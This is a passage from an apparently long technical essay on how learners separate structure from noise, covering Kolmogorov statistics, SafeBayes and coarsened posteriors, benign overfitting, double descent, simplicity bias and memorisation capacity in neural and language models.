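The figure of 70 bits assumes that only sets built around one particular block are allowed. Kolmogorov allowed every finite set, including the set of all strings made by repeating *any* 50-bit block and flipping exactly 100 symbols. Stating this set takes only about 20 bits, since it doesn't specify the block. Picking out x then takes 50 bits for the block and 464 for the flips, which with the 20 bits for the set again makes 534. The rule now selects the 20-bit hypothesis, so the 50 bits that specify the block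 count as noise.

The pattern can still be used for prediction. A learner that predicts with the 20-bit set can work out the block from the first few repetitions, losing about 50 bits more in total than a learner that knew the block from the start. But it has to keep the data, or what it has inferred from them, and either compare up to 2^50 blocks or find a faster method. A learner that stores only the selected hypothesis and discards the data will lose the pattern, so for that learner the 50 bits that specify the block are not excess length.

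Gács and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a program may list a set without indicating when the list is complete. The set of all strings with complexity at most k is then optimal for every string of complexity k, so the only "structure" in the noisy pattern is the number 534. They concede that the minimal sufficient statistic reveals little of interest when used without restrictions.

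Kolmogorov's requirement that the program stop excludes the set of all strings of complexity at most k, because specifying the complete list would take about k bits. However, for most strings x of complexity k, a program can calculate a number from k and stop after listing that many strings of complexity at most k, with x among them. The resulting set is almost as short to describe as the full set would be without the stopping requirement, and it is just as uninformative.

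The remedy is to apply the rule only to sets that suit the learner's purpose, such as Markov chains or repeated blocks. Gács and colleagues compare the choice to looking at a painting, where the relevant information may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail. The boundary between regularity and noise therefore depends on both the string and the kind of model the learner wants. Restricting the sets also limits what a failed search can show. *Orbits as Strong Models* considers only sets generated by symmetries and warns that a string with no good model of this kind may have little symmetric structure without being random.

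### Strings that are almost all structure

For some strings, the rule removes no noise even when every finite set is allowed as a model. Gács and colleagues prove that for every length n there are strings of complexity about n that are not typical of any much simpler set. The minimal sufficient statistic of such a string is essentially the string itself. A string of coin tosses has the same complexity, but describing its minimal sufficient statistic takes only a few bits beyond those that specify the string's length.

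Such strings are very unlikely to occur by chance. If a program can compute the source's probabilities, the chance that a string's minimal sufficient statistic is r bits longer than the smallest possible for its complexity falls roughly as 2^−r, times a factor that depends on the source. At 30 bits, 2^−r is about one in a billion. These strings also contain a lot of information about which programs stop, which no algorithm can decide in general. The mathematician Leonid Levin, who worked on Kolmogorov's question in the 1970s, doubts that strings with much of this information exist in the world.

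Nobody can produce a string and prove that its sophistication is very high. If a reliable proof system could show that some string has a sophistication above a million bits, a program could search through all its proofs and print the first such string. That program might need only a few thousand bits, which would then limit the string's complexity. But sophistication can't exceed complexity by more than a constant, because the set containing only that string is always available as a model, so the proof would be wrong.

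A learner can still use the rule without such proofs. It can reject a 304-bit hypothesis for the noisy pattern by finding the 70-bit one and checking that the total is about the same. It can't show in general that no shorter hypothesis would work, so some of the bits it keeps may be unnecessary.

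## Repairs when every available hypothesis is wrong

A learner can often avoid storing noise by choosing the shortest hypothesis whose total description length is near the minimum. This rule gives little protection when every available hypothesis is wrong, because each longer hypothesis may lower the total a little further. Cai and colleagues proved that the number of components in a misspecified mixture grows without limit in this way. To prevent such growth, or the overfitting in the regression with half its points at zero, a learner has to disregard some of the apparent patterns in the data, and someone has to choose how much it disregards.

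### Giving the data less weight

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by its *likelihood*, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. A *tempered posterior* first raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

P(H|D, η) ∝ P(H) · P(D|H)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner keeps its prior whatever it observes. At η = 0.4, 100 observations change the odds between two hypotheses only as much as 40 would under Bayes' rule. Statisticians also call the result a power, fractional or generalised posterior, and call η the learning rate.

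In regression, tempering works much like a stronger prior. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that, for a fixed set of features and a normal prior on the slopes, the average curve under the tempered posterior matches that of ridge regression with the penalty multiplied by 1/η. At η = 0.4, the penalty is 2.5 times as strong.

Raising the likelihood to a fixed power η below 1 delays the addition of components to a mixture but doesn't prevent it. If a second component improves the fit by 0.001 nats per observation, the standard posterior starts to favour it after about 14,400 observations. With η = 0.4, this happens after about 36,000. Tempering with a fixed η is better suited to the regression, where the best hypothesis is short but the posterior takes too long to settle on it.

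### How SafeBayes chooses the power

Grünwald and van Ommen show that choosing the η that minimizes the total log loss of the learner's averaged predictions on each new observation tends to select a value near 1 and doesn't repair the regression. The average over many bad curves had an excellent log loss there, so log loss doesn't reveal the problem.

SafeBayes changes one step. Instead of averaging the predictions and then taking the loss, it takes the loss of each hypothesis and then averages. If y_i is observation i and the averages run over the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 observations, the two scores are

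usual score = sum over i of log [ 1 / average of P(y_i|H) ]

SafeBayes score = sum over i of the average of log [ 1 / P(y_i|H) ].

The SafeBayes score is the loss the learner should expect if it draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior to predict with. Suppose two hypotheses have equal posterior weight, and one gives the next symbol a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The usual score uses their average prediction, 0.5, and adds 1 bit. The SafeBayes score adds the mean of their separate losses, 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which is 1.74 bits. If both hypotheses had given 0.5, each score would have added 1 bit. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that is spread over hypotheses that disagree, and this disagreement is what let the average predict better than every hypothesis in the set.

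The algorithm computes this score for each η on a list and picks the η with the lowest score, or the largest such η if there is a tie. In the main experiment, the list had 25 values, from 1 down to 1/256. Scoring them on 100 observations requires 2,500 posteriors. This takes little computation in linear regression, where formulas give each posterior directly, but it could be too much for a learner that needs a long simulation for each posterior.

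Another version of SafeBayes predicts each observation using the posterior average of the parameters, so it again uses a single member of the set. If the error variance is fixed in advance, this version picks the η that gives the smallest total squared error when predicting each next observation.

### What SafeBayes achieved

After 100 observations in the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4. Its curve stayed close to the true flat line, and its predictions were very good.

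In the main experiment, with 50 candidate features, half of the observations carried almost no information. A good method should need about twice as many observations as it would if the assumption about noise were right. SafeBayes needed about that many, and allowing 100 features instead of 50 hardly changed that number. It also converged quickly on the four features that matter, although it was not designed to count features. In small samples it tended to choose too few features.

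AIC, BIC and cross-validation chose the number of features badly. Grünwald and van Ommen also used leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, to choose η. This worked well when they scored the predictions by squared error and terribly when they scored them by log loss. So a good part of SafeBayes's success comes from scoring η by a loss that a misleading average cannot improve.

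When the assumption about noise was correct, SafeBayes predicted slightly worse than standard Bayes in the model-selection experiment. In ridge regression with all 50 features it predicted better, which surprised the researchers. They traced this to the prior, which gave high probability to slopes much larger than the true ones. When they drew the true slopes from the prior, standard Bayes predicted as well or slightly better.

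In ridge regression, the version that scores random draws still showed a trace of the original failure, but it estimated its own accuracy well. The version that scores the average parameters made smaller squared errors but overestimated their size. Another version, which scores random draws under a fixed error variance, was not competitive because its choice of η depended on the variance the user specified.

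Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes leads a learner to the best distribution in its set. The proof assumes a limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give the same observation, but no such limit exists for normal distributions with different means. The result also holds only for the average of all the posteriors computed so far, not for the latest one. The evidence that SafeBayes works well in regression therefore comes from experiments, mostly on data designed to make standard Bayes fail.

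SafeBayes uses the data to choose the learning rate η, but the user still has to decide what counts as a good prediction. If log loss is the only criterion, standard Bayes was already good enough.

### Tempering in large samples

According to *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), the choice of η can affect predictions in small samples but has no meaningful effect in moderate to large ones. For example, with a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, after 6 heads in 10 tosses, standard Bayes gives the next head a probability of 0.583, and a tempered posterior with η = 0.1 gives 0.533. After 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, both give 0.600. When predictions are this similar, the η that predicts best is not well defined.

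This doesn't contradict the results for SafeBayes. The theorem concerns samples large enough for the posterior to have concentrated, and the regression learner did badly because its posterior hadn't yet concentrated. The sample size required depends on the hypothesis set, since recovery took much longer with 100 features than with 50. A learner therefore can't tell from the number of observations alone whether tempering still matters.

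When the power η is chosen from the data, it varies from sample to sample, and results for a fixed power may no longer apply. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, give conditions under which the averages of a tempered posterior still converge and its mean is approximately normally distributed across large samples. Their results allow η to depend on the data in any way. These guarantees make a data-driven choice safer but don't identify the best one, and Ray and colleagues describe practical advice on choosing η as an open question.

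### Asking for approximate agreement

The number of components in a mixture keeps growing when the likelihood is raised to any fixed power, so stopping the growth requires a power that falls as data accumulate. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive such a power by assuming that some ideal data follow the model exactly and that the learner sees a slightly corrupted copy. Their *coarsened posterior* replaces the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis, used in ordinary Bayesian inference, with the probability that the hypothesis would produce data close to those observed.

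The learner measures closeness by the KL divergence between the observed and ideal frequencies. It seldom knows the size of the corruption, so it gives the permitted divergence R an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. A large α means the learner expects little corruption.

A nearly fair coin shows how this leads to a tempered posterior. Let x be the observed proportion of heads, X the ideal proportion and θ the chance of heads under the hypothesis.

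1. The divergence between the two proportions is about 2(x − X)² nats. The chance that R exceeds it is e^(−2α(x − X)²), which has the shape of a normal curve with variance 1/(4α).
2. In n tosses, X varies around θ approximately normally, with variance 1/(4n).
3. Averaging over the possible values of X adds the variances. The result is a normal curve in x − θ with variance (1/n + 1/α)/4.
4. An ordinary likelihood from m tosses has variance 1/(4m). The coarsened likelihood therefore matches that of m tosses, where 1/m = 1/n + 1/α.

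This gives m = αn/(α + n). A likelihood from m tosses with the same proportion of heads is the full likelihood raised to the power m/n, so

η = α/(α + n).

The effective sample size m can never exceed α. With α = 100 it grows like this:

| Observations | Power η | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 83 |
| 2,000 | 0.048 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 99 |

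The cap also limits the detail a mixture can pick up. A component with three parameters has to improve the fit by more than about (3/2) ln m / m nats per observation. With m at most 100, this threshold is never less than about 0.069 nats. Under Bayes' rule, it falls towards zero as data accumulate.

Miller and Dunson justify the approximation for data with finitely many possible values. They extend it to continuous data, time series and regression by analogy, and say its accuracy needs more testing.

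### A coin, two lopsided groups and 4,215 galaxies

In the paper's simplest example, a learner compares the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that its bias could be anything. The coin is fair, but recording errors make heads appear 51% of the time. To tolerate errors of about ε in the proportion of heads, the learner can set α = 1/(2ε²), which is 1,250 for ε = 0.02. If exactly 51% of 100,000 recorded tosses are heads, Bayes' rule gives the fair-coin hypothesis a probability of about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior gives it about 96%. If the proportion is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior gives the fair-coin hypothesis less than 1%.

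They also generated data from two groups with skewed distributions and fitted mixtures of up to ten normal components, using samples of 20 to 10,000 observations. The standard posterior shifted toward more components as the sample grew. With α = 100, the coarsened posterior strongly supported two components at large sample sizes. However, a typical mixture from the standard posterior matched the data distribution more closely. The coarsened learner gives up some predictive accuracy to get components that correspond to the groups.

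The velocities of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster provided a test on real data. For α between about 100 and 500, the components matched the three or four groups visible in a plot. The standard posterior split these groups into many small components. The test shows that α controls the level of detail, but it can't show which level is right because nobody knows the true number of groups.

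Coarsening can also save computing time, because a flatter posterior is easier to search. Miller and Dunson found these mixtures by a random search through the posterior, and they used ten times as many steps for the standard posterior as for the coarsened one. But the usual shortcut of assigning each observation to a component doesn't work for a tempered mixture.

### Who sets α?

In a regression, Miller and Dunson recommend α ≈ 2σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the typical error that the learner expects in the curve itself. This lets a scientist discuss α in terms of an expected error. They applied this approach to the birthweights of 2,379 babies, with 71 possible predictors. With a tolerance of about 45 grams (α = 100), the model typically included only body length. At about 20 grams, it also included the mother's weight and, less certainly, the length of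 the pregnancy. Standard Bayes included about ten predictors.

"Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening" conditions on the model's data being close to the observed data, rather than identical to it, and α sets how close. In a simulated regression, the paper uses the true curve to choose α = 50, which it calls "cheating". All the coarsened 95% intervals then contained the true coefficients, while several standard intervals were far off. But one coarsened interval was much wider than necessary. The exact value of α may matter less in other problems. For a time series in which each value depended on the previous four, plus a disturbance outside the model, any α from 100 to 1,200 put most of the posterior probability on the correct number of earlier values.

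If the model is right, a low α leaves the learner more uncertain than it needs to be. With α = 100, a learner estimating a coin's bias will remain uncertain by about 0.05, even after a million tosses. Miller and Dunson would like to infer α from the data, which would avoid this, but they leave open how to do it.

No purely data-driven choice of η can work in general for counting groups. A single lopsided group may have exactly the same distribution as two overlapping normal groups, in which case no sample could settle whether to tolerate the lopsidedness or add a component. The scientist has to know something about the shape of a real group. Choosing η for prediction is easier, because every new observation tests the last prediction.

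Coarsening and SafeBayes therefore repair different failures. In the polynomial regression with 100 observations, η = 0.4 requires an α of about 67, but a user who expected only slight corruption would choose a much larger α. SafeBayes would probably leave η near 1 for a large mixture, because the mixture's posterior concentrates well on the data distribution even as the number of components grows.

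### Charging more for length

In the comments on *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, one participant proposed weights that fall faster than 2^−length, which would break the near-tie between the exact program for the noisy pattern and the short distribution. The simplest such rule counts every bit of the hypothesis twice. After 1,000 symbols, the totals are:

| Hypothesis | Hypothesis + data | Ordinary total | Length counted twice |
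|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | almost 0 + 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pattern and flip rate | 65 + 469 | 534 | 599 |
| The same, with early flips stored | 300 + 234 | 534 | 834 |
| Exact program | 534 + 0 | 534 | 1,068 |

The tie is gone, and the exact program now ranks below even the fair coin. However, learning is slower. With the 5 bits for the flip rate included, the learner needs about 245 symbols instead of 122 before it ranks the pattern above the fair coin.

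For a learner that selects one hypothesis, giving extra weight to the hypothesis's length is equivalent to tempering. Doubling the length has the same effect on the choice as halving the number of bits for the data, so it corresponds to η = ½. The coarsened posterior corresponds to multiplying the length by 1 + n/α, which rises with the sample size n. A fixed multiplier can't stop a misspecified hypothesis from growing, for the same reason that a fixed η can't.

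Another participant objected that the winning program could itself be an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Suppose a general learner of this kind takes 200 bits to write down and internally weights programs by the ordinary 2^−length. As a single hypothesis, it has a doubled penalty of 400 bits. If the data come from a source whose description takes L bits, the learner needs at most about L bits more than the true distribution does to encode the data. The penalty and these extra bits add up to at most 400 + L, compared with a penalty of 2L for stating the true distribution directly. Whenever L is greater than 400, the learner is sure to have the smaller total.

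The noisy pattern needs only 65 bits, so it is safe. But the steeper penalty stops working for long hypotheses, the ones it was introduced for. The imitation may still predict well, because stored noise cancels out in a mixture. The learner does lose a specific account of the source, because the same 200-bit program would work for almost any data.

The objector also expected bad predictions. A program that a real computer can finish has to limit its number of steps. A hypothesis built on such an approximation may predict well until it reaches the limit and then fail, and the learner would find out only afterward. The proposer replied that nobody could yet show that every approximation must have this flaw, and they didn't settle the question. The objection to the charge itself doesn't depend on the answer.

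The evasion requires a hypothesis that can use earlier data. If each hypothesis must label one photograph at a time without seeing the labels of the others, a short program can't learn from past labels. A steeper complexity penalty could then favor "this rule, with 5% random errors" over "this rule, plus a list of the errors". But if the errors follow a pattern, the benefit of learning it grows with every photograph. The penalty would have to grow as well, and its size would again depend on whether the user thinks the hypothesis should explain the errors.

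### Predicting only some features

A learner can also shrink its task. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* observes that people ignore most of their data and try to predict only the important parts. This changes which regularities are worth storing. A learner scored on everything it sees should prefer a rule that saves one bit per observation on the background of a picture to one that saves half a bit on the object in front. A learner scored only on the object has no use for the background rule.

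Ignoring detail works best when the chosen features follow a law of their own. The post's example is a cellular automaton in which a simpler automaton predicts whether regions will have the same or different densities of black and white. Such a simplification is a *coarse-graining*. Let F be the law for the full state s, c the function that picks out the features, and G a law for the features alone. The coarse-graining is exact if

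c(F(s)) = G(c(s)) for every state s.

In the elementary automaton rule 90, a cell is on at the next step exactly when one of its two neighbours is on and the other is off. Over two steps, each cell depends in the same way on only the cells two places to its left and right. A learner that keeps only every second cell and every second step can therefore predict the remaining cells perfectly, since they also follow rule 90.

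A coarse law usually holds for most states but not all. If it predicts each feature correctly 90% of the time, independently of the rest, the discarded detail appears as noise at a rate of 0.1, and each prediction takes 0.469 bits. The post argues that such a law is still enough to beat chance. It also suggests adding an explicit noise distribution for the ignored detail and choosing the hypothesis that best accounts for the data with the noise included. The result is only as good as the noise distribution, as the polynomial regression showed.

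### Letting prediction decide what to keep

Instead of picking features by hand, a learner can let their value for prediction decide. Susanne Still and James Crutchfield used *lossy compression*, which deliberately discards part of the data, to separate structure from noise in this way. Let R be a summary of the past. A standard form of the trade-off is to choose the summary that minimises

I(past; R) + β · I(past; future | R).

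Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The first term is the amount of information about the past that the learner keeps. The second is the predictive information lost, which is what the past could still reveal about the future once the learner has the summary. The learner will keep up to β more bits about the past to avoid losing one bit of predictive information.

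Suppose the past contains three independent features that each take one bit to remember. The first provides 0.5 bits of information about the future, the second 0.02 bits, and the third none. With β = 10, remembering the first lowers the sum by 5 − 1 = 4 bits and remembering the second raises it by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits, so the learner keeps only the first. Above β = 50 it also keeps the second, but it never keeps the third. If β is 1 or less, no summary lowers the sum, because a summary can't contain more information about the future than it does about the past.

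Unlike total description length, this trade-off always treats the stored flips of the noisy pattern as waste, because they carry no information about the future. But I(past; R) measures only how much the learner must remember about the past, not the length of the program that makes the summary and predicts from it. A learner with little room for programs needs a separate penalty for program length.

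The formula also assumes that the learner knows how the past and future are related. In practice the learner has to estimate this from a sample, and an accident in the sample can look like predictive information. It can catch such mistakes by testing how much a summary helps it predict data it has set aside. This test can't determine β, which depends on how much memory the learner has and how much harm a wrong prediction does to it.

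## Large models that fit noise and still predict well

Large neural networks can fit every training example, noise included, and still predict new data well. The remedies for overfitting try to keep noise out of the hypothesis, and this result seems to show that doing so is unnecessary. It is the strongest empirical objection to the view that a learner must avoid storing noise.

### Fitting random labels

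In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

| Network | Parameters | New images correct, true labels | Training images correct, random labels | New images correct, random labels |
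|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. Fitting the random labels took only a few times longer, although there was nothing to learn from them. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

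If a network can fit any labels, limits on what it can fit don't explain why it predicts well after training on the true labels. Explicit penalties don't explain it either. Penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped images together raised the small Inception network's accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that storing noise is harmless.

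### Double descent

In least squares, the expected error grows without limit as the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured the error beyond that point. They classified handwritten digits using a weighted sum of N random waves, with weights fitted to 10,000 examples. When N is greater than 10,000, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and the researchers used the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the *minimum-norm* solution.

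As N increased, the error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Past the peak, the error fell again and ended lower than it had ever been before the peak. The limit with infinitely many waves predicted best. Belkin and colleagues named this fall, rise and second fall *double descent*. They found a similar curve for a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The network could fit the data perfectly once it had about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class. Only about 50 hidden units are needed to reach that number. Random forests, which average many decision trees, produced a curve of the same shape.

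Their explanation is that at the peak, practically only one set of weights fits the data exactly, however wild the resulting curve. With additional features, more sets of weights fit exactly, and the one with the smallest norm usually gives a smoother curve. In a small demonstration with ten data points, the norm of the weights (scaled for the number of features) fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother.

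### Where the noise goes

A simple regression shows how a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. Suppose the target depends only on one strong feature with variance 1 and random noise with variance σ². Another D weak features, each with a tiny variance, have no effect on the target. The learner has 100 observations and uses the minimum-norm weights that fit them exactly.

The single weight on the strong feature can't match 100 different noise values, so the weak features have to fit them. When D is large, each observation's pattern of weak features is almost unrelated to the others. The learner can fit the noise in one observation by adding a small multiple of that observation's pattern to the weights. Thousands of tiny contributions then add up to the noise value at that observation. A new observation has a different pattern, so the contributions there have mixed signs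 and mostly cancel.

If the weak features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the stored noise adds an expected squared error of about σ² · n/(D − n − 1) to each new prediction. With n = 100:

| Weak features | Error on the sample | Extra error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | about 11σ² |
| 200 | 0 | about 1.0σ² |
| 1,000 | 0 | about 0.11σ² |
| 10,000 | 0 | about 0.01σ² |

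In every row, the learner has fit all the noise in its sample. How much this harms its predictions depends on how many directions it can spread that noise over.

The weak features also absorb some of the real signal. If their variances add up to V, the fitted weight on the strong feature is about n/(n + V) of its true value. With n = 100, the weight is about 1% too small when V = 1 and half its true value when V = 100. The weak features therefore act like the penalty in ridge regression, even though nobody chose one.

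### When an exact fit is harmless, costly or ruinous

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this idea into general conditions. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance). For the directions that remain after the first k, define two effective counts:

r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

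R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v²_{k+1} + v²_{k+2} + …)

If D directions remain and all have the same variance, both counts equal D. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, the extra error from noise is then

σ² · (k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k\* strong coefficients, and the second is the error from the noise spread over the weak ones. In the example with 10,000 weak features, k\* is 1 and R is 10,000, so each term is 0.01. An exact fit is harmless only if the strong directions are few compared with n and the weak ones far outnumber n and have fairly similar variances. The total variance must also be small compared with n times the largest variance, or the learner will lose the signal.

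These conditions are hard to meet. If k\* exceeds a fixed fraction of n, the extra error stays above a fixed fraction of σ², however much data the learner collects. This happens when the variances fall as 1/k², because the remaining directions are never numerous enough. When there are infinitely many directions with fixed variances of roughly 1/k^α, an exact fit becomes harmless only if α = 1 and an extra logarithmic factor keeps the total variance finite. The conditions are easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. Adding a little independent noise to every input can then be enough, because it creates many weak directions of equal variance.

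The choice of norm matters too. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to norms other than the sum of squares and finds that results for normally distributed data can fail badly for data with other distributions.

Fitting noise does moderate harm to nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example and so fits its training data perfectly. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each recorded label has a 10% chance of being wrong. The best possible rule then disagrees with 10% of new labels. With plenty of data, the nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, the chance that exactly one of the stored and new labels is wrong. More data won't reduce that figure, but the rule is still far better than guessing.

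*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls this middle case *tempered* overfitting and presents evidence that many networks used in practice overfit this way. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with partly random labels fit that description. In many real cases, then, storing noise does reduce a large network's accuracy, though often by much less than a textbook curve through noisy points would suggest.

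If fitting noise really doesn't make predictions worse, the learner has not overfitted in the usual sense. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) therefore use the term "benign interpolation" in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They also report an objection by Curth and colleagues, who found that for several simpler methods the second descent disappears if one counts effective parameters instead of nominal ones. That analysis did not cover deep networks.

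### Does this refute description-length reasoning?

Minimum description length is often applied with a shortcut that counts ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, where n is the number of training examples. This shortcut fails for the small Inception network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. It gives about 13 million bits for the parameters, while listing all the labels takes 166,000. A learner using the formula would therefore reject the network, even though it classifies 86% of new images correctly.

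The formula assumes that the data pin down every parameter. In a neural network, many changes to the weights hardly alter the output, so stating those weights precisely is a waste of bits. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, corrects for this in Bayesian learning. Take all the parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, the prior probability of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. Since n observations can detect differences in loss of about 1/n, averaging over the parameters costs about

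λ ln n nats

more than using the best setting. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the familiar ½ ln n for each. But suppose a model predicts y as a · b · x when x in fact has no effect on y. If a is zero, b can be anything, and the reverse. The region of good settings is then much larger, and λ is ½ instead of 1. Two parameters therefore cost no more than one. The result describes Bayesian averaging in large samples, and λ is hard to calculate for a big network, but it explains why a parameter count can greatly overstate complexity.

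*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) proposes a more direct measure of complexity, the size of the trained network's file after compression. Larger networks often compress to smaller files after training, so a network with more parameters can be less complex by this measure. As a network gets wider, the number of directions in which changing the weights noticeably raises the loss also changes, growing up to the double-descent peak and then falling. This number depends partly on how the parameters are written, and Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks compress better. A small compressed size also gives a useful bound on a network's error. For one network with millions of parameters, the bound on CIFAR-10 error is 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

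Wilson uses polynomials to show that the same thing can happen without a neural network. A 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of x predicted as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one. This held for three targets and at every sample size. The penalised curve uses high powers only if the data require them, so its maximum order is a poor guide to the length of the final hypothesis.

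Stored noise still takes up space in the compressed file. Suppose someone changes 10% of the 50,000 labels to random wrong classes. Recording these changes takes about 0.79 bits per label, or 39,000 bits in total. If a network fits the changed labels exactly, anyone who has it and the images can recover every change, so the network's description must almost always contain those 39,000 bits. A network that learned only the true labels could have a description shorter by that amount. But a two-part code would then have to list the exceptions, so the total length would be about the same, as it was for the noisy pattern.

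Benign interpolation is therefore consistent with description-length reasoning, and the 39,000 excess bits are harmless. The experiments instead undermine the practice of diagnosing overfitting from a parameter count or a perfect fit.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

The minimum-norm rule explains which exact fit a linear model selects. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied the same question for neural networks in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions.

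They first gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Any given simple function came up far more often than any given complex one. The researchers estimated a function's complexity by compressing the list of its 128 outputs, and found that its probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. These two effects nearly cancelled, so the network was about equally likely to produce a simple function or a complex one. Picking functions uniformly at random would almost never produce a simple one.

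Next they trained the network on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any training set of this size, and a learner that picks one of them at random predicts no better than chance. The network did far better than chance when the target function was simple.

The researchers then weakened the network's preference for simple functions by starting from larger random weights. The network still fitted the training data perfectly but predicted much worse on simple targets. The simplest functions remained about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but this bias was too weak to outweigh the far greater number of complex functions.

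Another test used 100 training inputs and discarded every function above a chosen complexity. The error of the learner that picked at random grew in proportion to that limit. For the strongly biased network, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference. Allowing long hypotheses is therefore harmful mainly when the learner's preference for short ones is too weak, as one would expect from a prior of 2^−length.

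This is good evidence that the preference causes the good predictions, because the researchers varied it directly. But the networks were tiny and the targets contained no noise. With complex targets, both networks predicted badly.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a preference for simple functions doesn't explain good prediction by itself. How simple a single function is depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to accuracy without an assumption about the data. The failures on complex targets support their argument. Wilson and Mingard and colleagues both assume that real data have simple structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that this may be true in particular fields, partly because of how people collect and organise data, but they want an argument for it in each case.

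### How much can a network memorise?

If stored noise is harmless only while a model has room for it, the model's capacity matters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities, and so contained 704 bits. The sequences had no pattern to learn, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode them had to come from memorization.

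The total rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

These figures are lower bounds and depend on how the model is trained. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier studies. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), previous work measured 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.

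Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text, counting as memorised only the bits a model saved beyond what a reference model trained on much more text could save. Predictions of new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly once the training set exceeded it. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training set no more often than passages they had never seen.

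The researchers suggest, as "one theory", that a model with no room left for individual examples must save space by using what the examples have in common. The timing fits this theory, but a larger training set also gives more evidence of common patterns, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a related effect in adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model, when they are trained on random data. One adapter trained on the largest data set fully memorised no sequences. But the number of bits it needed to encode unseen random sequences fell from 1,068 to about 840, because it had learned the general statistics of random tokens. Training was short, though, and the memorisation measure ignored partly learned sequences.

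Large language models are usually trained on far more data than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, too little for an exact copy even if the text were compressed a hundredfold. Results about models that fit all their data exactly therefore have little bearing on how such a model learns.

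### Does a full memory force a network to generalise?

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) varied the size of the network while keeping the data fixed, to separate the effect of capacity from that of the amount of data. They trained small transformers on half of the possible problems in division modulo a prime number, where every answer follows from an exact rule. For the prime 113, that is 6,328 problems, whose answers would take about 43,000 bits to memorise. These networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising the answers should take about 55,000 parameters.

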